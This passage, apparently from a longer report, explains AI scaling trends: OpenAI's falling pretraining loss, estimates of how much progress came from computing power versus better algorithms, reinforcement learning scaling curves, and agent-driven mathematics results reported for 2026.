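The loss hardly changed between GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reinforcement learning and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. The loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. An unreleased model has reached a loss of 0.732, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report, 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). That model gives the correct token a probability of 48% on average, compared with about 40% for GPT-4o.

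METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, calculated how much the fall in loss had sped up in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI published, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

A scaling law with steady growth in training compute doesn't predict this acceleration. If compute grows five times a year and the methods stay the same, the loss above E shrinks by about a quarter each year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. An acceleration requires a sudden increase in compute, better methods, better training text, or a combination of these.

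*gw's Shortform* (2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the acceleration. It argues that OpenAI had trouble scaling up its pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept buying chips. When OpenAI fixed the problem, it could apply two years of research and a large amount of spare computing power within a few months. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model of March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, part of the acceleration is OpenAI catching up with its own earlier trend, and the new rate may not last.

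Some of the acceleration may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer cut a passage into 250 tokens and the new one cuts it into 240. A model with a loss of 0.90 per token under the old tokenizer has a total loss of 225 on the passage. A new model that predicts the passage equally well has the same total, but its loss per token is 0.94. That difference is larger than the whole improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, models may have improved more in the flat years before 2026 than the losses suggest.

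The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that a similar artefact might explain the curve's shape. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely, though he notes that OpenAI admits its set of test code is small. A change of tokenizer in 2024 also couldn't explain a steep fall that began in 2026.

Broader measures of capability did not speed up in the same way, which is more puzzling. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, stayed on its earlier trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December. Models differ in how much they benefit from producing more tokens, such as by reasoning at length before answering, and loss doesn't measure this. METR presented this as a hypothesis in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

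Garfinkel's reasoning applies here too. If loss fell seven times as fast while capability kept rising at its old rate, each reduction in loss seems to have produced less capability than before. But reinforcement learning supplied most of the earlier gains. It could have contributed less in 2026 while pretraining contributed more, and the index would still have risen in a straight line.

### Kaplan's doubts about loss

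Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and later co-founded Anthropic, replied to OpenAI on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports Anthropic's own losses, which also fall over time. Because each company tests its models on its own code, readers can compare how fast the two companies' losses fall, but not the losses themselves.

Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, since researchers can use it to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three problems with using it as a limit.

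His first objection, that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning, matters most for judging progress. oaoage reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the capability index. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is larger, at 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also highlights this pair and credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain.

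Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change the measured loss without making the model better or worse, by changing the mixture of training text or the format of the test. For example, a model that trains on more code will usually predict code better, even if it becomes no better at anything else. His third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which might be the more dangerous kind of training.

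Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress pretraining loss doesn't capture. He compared downloadable models from different dates that had the same loss. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. So about half of the progress in these models came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov wasn't sure that the result would hold for the leading companies' private models.

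Despite this serious limitation, loss is still useful. It is one of the few measurements that remain comparable across years, because models don't run out of room to improve on it as they do on most exams. However, it tracks only one of the two main sources of progress.

### Computation or better methods?

The published figures don't show how much of the fall in loss came from more computing power and how much from better methods. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka wrote that he would love to see it plotted against training compute. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell whether the 2026 models used ten or a thousand times as much computation as GPT-4.5.

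Working backwards from the loss isn't possible either, because OpenAI has not published E. The loss fell from 0.876 for GPT-4.5 to 0.732 for the unreleased model. The worked example assumed that each tenfold increase in computation removes a third of the loss above E. On that assumption, the old methods would have needed about 15 times as much computation to achieve this fall if E for OpenAI's code is 0.5, and about 300 times as much if it is 0.65. Both values are consistent with the chart.

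Even a full list of training compute would not show exactly how much progress came from compute and how much from better methods, because some methods work better at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token, might use about 10% less computation than an ordinary network in a run of 10^20 FLOP, but be four times as efficient in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A company that adopts this method and increases its computation at the same time gets a gain that neither change would have produced alone, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

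The most direct test would be to train one model at 2026 scale with 2023 methods and text, and another at 2023 scale with 2026 methods and text, much as Hippke ran old and new chess programs at different speeds. The second run would be cheap by OpenAI's standards, but the first would take a very large amount of computing power to produce an outdated model.

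## How much progress is owed to computing power and how much to algorithms

Nobody has published that test at 2026 scale, so researchers have had to estimate the contributions of computing power and better methods from existing models. They usually begin by measuring algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance.

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance, such as a score on a test, and comparing how much computation an old method and a newer one need to reach it. If the old method needs 100 units and the new one needs 25, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. "Algorithm" here covers the design of the network, the training procedure and usually the choice of training data, so in practice it means everything except the amount of computation.

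### Matching AlexNet with less computation

To calculate their 44-fold saving, Hernandez and Brown retrained AlexNet, which had the right answer among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs. They then trained about 15 popular networks on the same dataset and counted the computation each one used to match that score.

GoogLeNet, from 2014, did about 2.6 times as much calculation per photograph as AlexNet but needed only an eleventh as many passes through the photographs to match it, so it used 4.3 times less computation overall. EfficientNet, from 2019, did half as much calculation per photograph as AlexNet and needed one twenty-second as many passes, so it used 44 times less computation. On average, the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. At the usual rate of Moore's Law, chips would have become 11 times as efficient over the same seven years.

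The figure of 44 depends on fairly arbitrary details. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62. If its designers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold.

The chosen level of performance can matter much more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to the results of over a hundred image networks. They estimated that the computation needed to get 60% of photographs right on the first guess halved every 7.7 months, while the computation needed to get 88% right halved every three weeks. An old method can reach the easy target with a moderately bigger machine, but it might need an enormous amount of computation to reach the hard one, and all of that computation is then counted as a saving from the new method.

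The same problem affects any new ability. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a top professional at Go. Hernandez and Brown think an earlier game-playing program, scaled up to match it, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much computation. Their own count starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's improvement on what came before. They therefore think 44 may greatly underestimate algorithmic progress in image recognition.

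### Language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate of algorithmic progress for text. Retraining hundreds of old language models would have been expensive, so they used published results, along with some from their own tests, for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The tests measured how well each model predicted Wikipedia articles or news text.

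They then took the scaling law that relates loss to parameters and training text, and added the date. In their version, a parameter or a word of training text is worth more in a later model, because the methods for using it have improved. Put together, this amounts to:

effective computation = actual computation × 2^(t/h)

Here t is the number of months since some starting date, and h is the number of months algorithmic efficiency takes to double. Ho and colleagues found that an h of about 8 months best fitted the results, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

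They also estimated that the transformer contributed about as much as a sevenfold increase in computation would have, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate, though the range runs from threefold to 46-fold.

Part of the uncertainty arises because developers adopted better methods and bought more chips at the same time, so it's hard to tell which lowered the loss. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that this overlap may have inflated the estimate of total progress about tenfold. The method also can't separate better training techniques from better training text, and Ho and colleagues count both as algorithmic progress.

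### Turning growth rates into shares

Suppose training compute doubles every 6 months and algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8 months. In two years, compute doubles four times, growing 16-fold, and efficiency doubles three times, so each unit of compute does 8 times as much. Effective computation therefore grows 16 × 8, or 128-fold. Four of the seven doublings come from computing power, so its share of the growth is 4/7, or about 57%.

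People count doublings because the two kinds of growth multiply each other. Any doubling of effective computation has the same value, whether it comes from more chips or from a better method. The general formula is:

share of computing power = log(growth in compute) ÷ [log(growth in compute) + log(growth in efficiency)]

Training compute grew about a millionfold from 2014 to 2023, and Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms contributed another factor of 22,000. A million is about 20 doublings and 22,000 is about 14, so computing power accounts for 58% of the total doublings. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, the fast end of their range, the share would be 43%. At the slow end, it would be 70%.

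For the largest AI experiments from 2012 to 2018, Hernandez and Brown combined a 25-fold gain in efficiency with OpenAI's estimate of 300,000-fold growth in compute. By this calculation, computing power accounts for 80% of the progress. They described the calculation as speculative and thought the 25-fold figure was probably too low.

These shares describe effective computation rather than performance. To divide an improvement in performance, Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, as did Erdil and Besiroglu. This method from game theory divides a joint gain among the people who produced it. Suppose an old method on an old machine scores 20 points. A new method on the old machine scores 30, the old method on a new machine scores 40, and the new method on the new machine scores 70. If the method changes first, it gets credit for 10 points and the machine for 40. If the machine changes first,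 it gets credit for 20 points and the method for 30. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which is 20 points for the method and 30 for the machine.

By this measure, larger models and more training text accounted for 60–95% of the improvement in language models, and better algorithms for the remaining 5–40%. For image networks, algorithms accounted for 25–70%, roughly as much as computing power. In both fields, computing power mattered more in the later years.

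The method alone adds 10 points and the machine alone adds 20, but together they add 50, which brings the score to 70. The extra 20 points come only from the combination, and the Shapley value assigns half of them to each. This convention is reasonable if the extra is small, but Gundlach and colleagues found that for language models the extra may be most of the gain.

### Where did the factor of 22,000 come from?

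Ho and colleagues noted that no two models in their data differed in efficiency by close to 22,000-fold. The figure came from extending a trend over nine years. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find a gain of that size by testing individual innovations.

They began with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older version and measured how much more computation the network then needed to reach the same loss. These were the savings from the modern versions:

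| Component | Saving in computation |
|---|---|
| Rule each unit applies to its sum | 1.17 times |
| Way of marking the order of the words | 1.44 times |
| Schedule for shrinking the adjustments during training | under 1.05 times |
| Rescaling numbers before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| Rule for turning errors into adjustments | 1.67 times |

Multiplying even these modest savings together overstates their combined effect. For four changes made since 2017, the separate savings multiply to a 3.55-fold gain, but when the team reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33-fold. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a complete Model T because its other parts don't suit the old engine, so testing each part this way would overrate them all.

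The team also compared the transformer with an LSTM, a type of network that many language researchers used before 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer can use any earlier token directly. At this small scale, the transformer with all the modern components needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues then included generous estimates from other research for improvements they hadn't tested: a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better training text and 1.6 for better tokenizers. The combined factor was about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

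They found a likely explanation by training both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and about 20 million for LSTMs. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the unavoidable minimum, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Their fitted curves imply that ten times the computation improves a transformer about as much as 24 times the computation improves an LSTM. The changes to transformers since 2017, by contrast, helped by about the same factor at every size.

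A second gain that depends on scale came from the 2022 correction to OpenAI's advice on how to divide computation between model size and training text. The old advice did little harm to small models, but the harm grew with model size.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. In the revised version of their paper, switching from LSTMs to transformers reduces the computing needed at that scale by a factor of 352, the corrected advice by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a reduction of about 3,360 times. Counted in doublings, the first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of it. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better training text might account for some of the difference.

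The team extrapolated the curves by a factor of more than 50,000 beyond their largest experiments, which used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. When they made the gap between the two curves' slopes 25% narrower or wider, the total ranged from 485 to almost 36,000. They also found very little earlier research on scaling up LSTMs, and years of tuning might narrow the gap. But they trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers probably have a larger advantage on longer passages, where an LSTM's summary has to hold more.

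The factor of 3.7 for the corrected advice looks too high for real models, because it assumes developers had followed the old advice exactly. Under the formula Gundlach and colleagues use for the old advice, a developer with GPT-3's training compute would have built a model of about 500 billion parameters. OpenAI gave GPT-3 175 billion, so it had less to gain from the correction. But the switch to transformers is by far the larger of the two changes. The measured gap grows from 7.9 to 29 within the experiments, and that part of the result doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

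### Why the credit can't be divided cleanly

A hypothetical example illustrates the problem. Suppose a new method needs half as much computation as the old one at 10^16 FLOP, and this advantage doubles each time the new method's computation grows tenfold.

| Computation given to the new method | Computation the old method needs to match it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 2 × 10^16 FLOP | 2 times |
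| 10^18 FLOP | 8 × 10^18 FLOP | 8 times |
| 10^20 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 32 times |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 128 times |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 512 times |

This method would be mildly useful to a university group with a few graphics cards but indispensable to a large company, because the old method would need 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the estimate for Grok 4, to match a 10^24 FLOP run with the new one.

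Now suppose a company moves from the old method at 10^16 FLOP to the new method at 10^24 FLOP. Effective computation, measured by what the old method would need for the same result, grows about 51 billion times. If the company buys the bigger machines first, the machines supply a factor of 100 million and the method supplies the remaining 512, so computing power gets 75% of the credit and the method 25%. If the company adopts the method first, while it still has its small machines, the method supplies only a factor of 2, so computing power gets 97% of the credit and the method 3%.

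Both calculations are correct. The first measures how much the method helps someone with a large machine and the second how much it helps someone with a small one, so an average of the two would not describe anyone's actual situation.

The example also shows how an increase in computation can be mistaken for algorithmic progress. Suppose the company keeps the new method unchanged and increases its computation from 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP. Its advantage over the old method grows from 32-fold to 512-fold, so someone comparing the two may record a 16-fold improvement in algorithms, even though the company only bought more chips. Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect with real networks, using a series of ever larger transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design. The series appears to gain about 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as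 ordinary transformers throughout.

Sometimes an old method stops improving, and no amount of computation would let it match the new one. The new method's saving in computation is then infinite, so it can't be used to work out how much progress came from computing power and how much from algorithms.

The transformer was a very good idea, and it made large machines more valuable. In the 2008 argument, McCarthy and Yudkowsky thought a good enough idea would make them unnecessary. Like the type of unit used in AlexNet, the transformer can look useless on a small machine. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that when Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 digit network, he also tried a miniature transformer for images with the same amount of computation, and it did badly.

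### Do large machines lead researchers to large-scale methods?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up their own progress without more computing power. The answer depends partly on whether better algorithms can keep raising capability on a fixed set of machines.

The usual assumption is that capability depends on algorithmic quality A multiplied by training compute T:

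C = A × T

An appendix to the paper gives an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

In the second formula, better algorithms help only until A equals T. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 leaves C at 10,000, because the machine is too small to use the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues accept that Gundlach's team has shown that the first formula is wrong for AI so far.

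They then suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large machines because those were the machines they had. A researcher whose employer doubles its computing power every few months has little reason to look for methods that get the most from a small training run, while someone with only a small machine has little incentive to develop methods that need a large one and can't check that they work. So if growth in computing power stopped, researchers, or AI systems doing their work, might turn to small-scale methods and make faster progress with them than the record suggests.

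Image recognition gives this idea some support. Two of the networks that Hernandez and Brown tested, MobileNet and ShuffleNet, came from teams who had a reason to look for savings at small scale, because they wanted networks that could run on phones. MobileNet matched AlexNet's performance with 11 times less computation, and ShuffleNet did so with up to 25 times less.

Small language models have also improved faster than Gundlach's experiments would suggest. Cunningham and colleagues write that better algorithms made it 700 times quicker to train a model to GPT-2's loss between 2019 and 2026. At that rate, training time halved about every nine months at a fixed and fairly modest scale. But faster chips also reduce training time, so algorithms may account for less than the full 700-fold gain.

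Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that the computation major developers needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell 50-fold in about two years. Some of this progress depended on the computation used for larger models, because many small models are trained partly on the answers of much larger ones. That computation isn't counted in the small model's total.

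Whether Cunningham and colleagues are right matters a lot for predicting what happens if the supply of chips stops growing, but much less for dividing the credit for past progress between computing power and algorithms. They argue that the methods of the past decade suited large machines because researchers had large machines. Moravec and Hooker had argued something similar about earlier generations of hardware.

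### Estimates from test scores

Most of these studies of language models measure how well a model predicts text, so they miss progress in reinforcement learning.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results instead. They combined 38 tests of different difficulty to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. To isolate the effect of computation, they looked at three families of Llama models, each of which Meta had trained with one recipe at several sizes. The differences within a family therefore come mainly from computation. This let them estimate how much of the improvement in the best models came from something other than computation.

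Their central estimate is that the computation needed for a given level of capability fell sixfold each year, compared with about threefold implied by the earlier study of text prediction. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on the capability scale. Better algorithms would have supplied about 0.3 of those points with no growth in computation, accounting for slightly more than half of the gain. But the yearly saving could be anything from nothing to 50-fold, mainly because the Llama 3.1 models gained less from extra computation than the two earlier families did, and nobody has explained why. The researchers also had to assume that algorithms help equally at every scale, because they didn't have enough data to test this.

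Mertens and colleagues studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They estimated how scores on MMLU-Pro depend on training compute, release date and developer. Compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Methods that spread across the industry improved performance as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have, while the compute behind the top model grew almost 5,000-fold. Measured in doublings, compute accounts for 81% of the two gains combined.

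The figure of 5,000 looks too high. The two top models were Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Five thousand times that is 4 × 10^27 FLOP, several times the estimate for Grok 4, a later model. If GPT-4.5 took ten times as much computation as GPT-4, as Karpathy said, the growth was closer to 240-fold. Computing power's share then falls to 73%, still a clear majority.

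Mertens and colleagues also found that small developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as some other developers to reach the same score. Even within one company, after allowing for release dates, a model near the top of the efficiency range was 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom. Some of the less efficient models may have been designed for tasks, such as writing code, that a general exam doesn't measure.

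*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used a more practical measure, the time people saved on consulting, data analysis and management tasks when they worked with newer models. It attributes 56% of the saving to more training compute. The other 44% is a residual that includes better algorithms and people getting better at using the models.

These estimates mostly give computing power between about half and nine-tenths of the credit. They disagree partly because they measure different things.

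### What researchers think

In surveys in 2016 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences to imagine that one contribution to the previous decade's progress had been half as large. Different versions of the question halved the fall in computing hardware costs, researchers' effort, training data, funding or progress in algorithms. The surveys drew 352 and 2,778 respondents, though only some of them answered this question. Those who did generally considered all five contributions important.

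Such answers can't be turned into shares of progress, because the losses overlap. With half the growth in hardware, researchers would have trained smaller models, but they would also have discovered fewer methods, because they would have run fewer and smaller experiments. This second loss could be large. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for the final training runs of its models, and the rest for experiments. If other companies do the same, researchers needed a great deal of computing power to find the improvements that these studies credit to algorithms.

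## Whether more computing power brings breakthroughs soon, as of 2026

Since 2024, developers have used more and more computing power after pretraining, both to train language models further with reinforcement learning and to let them work longer on each problem. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from such techniques.

### Computation after pretraining

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answers, as with a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass certain tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and a checking program gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each incorrect one 0. A common training method then compares each reward with the average for that problem.

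Suppose 3 of 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.19, so training makes the reasoning in the correct attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.81, and the reasoning in the others less likely, with a weight of 0.19. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers pretrain first because a network with random parameters would almost never solve a hard problem by accident.

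A finished model can use extra computation in several ways. It can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 100 times as much computation as writing a 100-token answer. It can also attempt a problem many times, and a program then picks the most common answer or the one that scores best on a check. Or a company can set up a team of agents, copies of the model that run code, look things up and message each other for hours or days without a person prompting each step.

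### The measured curves

OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, made this approach widely known. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high school students. Accuracy rose steadily each time OpenAI multiplied either the amount of reinforcement learning or the computation o1 spent on reasoning.

o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using a trained scoring program to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. GPT-4o solved 9% with one attempt and only 13% with 64, because when many of a model's answers are wrong, the most common one is usually wrong too. Repeated attempts therefore do little for a model unless it is already fairly good.

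Extra attempts also help more if something can pick out the good ones. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 programming olympiad, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points by writing many programs and choosing which to submit. Choosing at random would have scored 156. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it didn't need to choose well and scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

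Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that the curves for o1 make the gains from more computation look better than they are, because each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the computation. The straight lines therefore show the same diminishing returns as in chess and Go.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord used the curves to compare the gains from reasoning and reinforcement learning. On the o1 chart, 100 times as much reasoning raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He estimates that matching a 100-fold increase in reasoning takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Developers could make such increases at first because they started from a very low base. Ord expects this to become impractical soon, leaving longer reasoning as the main source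 of further gains. That would be expensive, because users pay for the reasoning every time they run the model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that OpenAI removed the numbers from the bottom of the chart, and that a few points on one exam are weak evidence for a general rule. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability also falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. For example, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took o4-mini 43 million tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell less than the token count, by about threefold in eight months.

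Better methods can also make reinforcement learning itself more productive. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying this, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. (One GPU running for an hour is one GPU-hour.) They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

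share solved = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the computation spent so far, M is the amount at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, M is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1.

| Reinforcement learning | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1,000 GPU-hours | 23.6% |
| 10,000 GPU-hours | 40.0% |
| 100,000 GPU-hours | 56.4% |
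| 1,000,000 GPU-hours | 59.6% |

The last step uses 900,000 extra GPU-hours to gain about three percentage points.

Khatri's team fitted the formula to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and it predicted the second half closely. They also found that different training methods have different ceilings. Using more precise numbers in the last layer of the network raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. If the formula is right, no amount of extra computation would have got the old version past 52%. McCarthy's argument applies quite well, since a faster machine would only have reached the lower ceiling sooner. But the change is a small technical fix, and its effect would have been hard to measure without long runs on fast machines.

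The gains can be more regular in games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind to play Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game. They ranked the agents by comparing their scores on the same set of levels. Ten times the training computation added 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, so the better-trained agent would win about 80% of comparisons. Thompson and colleagues measured similar gains for chess and Go, though Elo points aren't strictly comparable across games.

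Zheng's team could predict results for runs with up to 100 times as much computation, but they don't think every game has such a law. In Craftax, over one range, the best network size shrank as computation increased. They connect this to a known problem in which an agent improving at one part of a game collects little experience of the others.

Pretraining still matters when models are also trained with reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small models on human chess games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. A lower pretraining loss predicted better results after reinforcement learning. The best way to divide computation between the two stages also depended on the total amount. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning grew from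 5% of a small computing budget to 32% of a large one.

Reinforcement learning mostly made the models more reliable. They became much more likely to solve a puzzle on the first attempt, but the larger models' chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed. On hard puzzles, the training sometimes led the model to choose correct moves it had almost never chosen before, and sometimes made wrong moves more likely.

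Developers began with very little reinforcement learning, as Ord said. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used about 100,000 GPU-hours of it to train R1-Zero, which Khatri's team puts at 3.75% of the computation for pretraining. A company starting at that ratio can increase its reinforcement learning about 27-fold before it uses as much computation as pretraining. OpenAI made a large part of that increase in one step, since o3 had more than ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. Once reinforcement learning uses as much computation as pretraining, further growth requires larger budgets or better methods.

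### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics is a favourable test of how far computation can go, because a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a proof. An agent can therefore try thousands of ideas and discard the ones that fail.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether speeds in an initially smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

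OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens of output. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

OpenAI didn't disclose the model's size, the number of chips or the total FLOP. Its executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents produced across all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the tokens for the Navier–Stokes problem would cost $6.5 million, but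 the agents ran on a stronger internal model whose costs nobody outside the company knows.

The token count also gives a rough estimate of the computation. If the model used a trillion parameters for each token, which is only a guess, producing 130 billion tokens at two FLOP per parameter would take 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is almost as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and it would have taken Roadrunner eight years. On the earlier assumptions about H100 chips, it would cost about $360,000. The real cost was probably much higher, because chips are less efficient when they generate text and this estimate leaves out everything the agents read.

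A better model mattered as much as the number of agents. OpenAI began the attempt on 1 September because a model it had been training since 28 August was far better at mathematics than earlier ones. Nearly 100 agents then settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI had also set agents to work on the other open Millennium problems, but it announced no solutions to them from this effort. It had moved many of the agents to Navier–Stokes partway through, so the effort did not fully test what they could do on the other problems.

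OpenAI's mathematicians also directed the agents' search, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Staff told different groups of agents to look for a proof or a disproof, gave them the Euler result, and passed useful findings from one group to another.

The origin of the method is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI heard about their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said the model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means, though the full Navier–Stokes solution did follow a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American. OpenAI says a rumour about solved problems prompted its attempt, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair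 released it. It also says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

The public evidence doesn't settle this dispute, which affects what the result shows about computing power. If the agents found the method themselves, a few million dollars of computation produced an idea that mathematicians had been missing for decades. If the method came from Buckmaster and Alpöge, the computation turned a promising idea into a finished proof, which is still remarkable but closer to what McCarthy would have expected.

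Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a clearer case of a machine finding an idea. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem in which a program must set each of n variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. Better methods take far fewer, but under the hypothesis the time must still grow exponentially with n. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents a method whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI released its own refutation on 26 October.

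Anthropic doesn't seem to have said how much computation the search used, so it can't be compared with the amount used for Navier–Stokes. The result also complicates the old argument over whether progress comes from ideas or machines, because here a machine supplied an idea that reduces the computation another problem needs.

Useful results don't always take this much computation once a model is trained. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. It got 49 final answers right at an average cost of under $3. At Astra's public prices, $3 buys about 60,000 tokens of output, and the Navier–Stokes agents used about two million times as many. For well-defined calculations like these, OpenAI had already done most of the necessary computation when it trained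 the model, but Astra's total training compute isn't public either.

### Where computation was not enough

A new way to train AI systems is harder to check than a proof, because an experiment can take days and its result varies slightly by chance each time.

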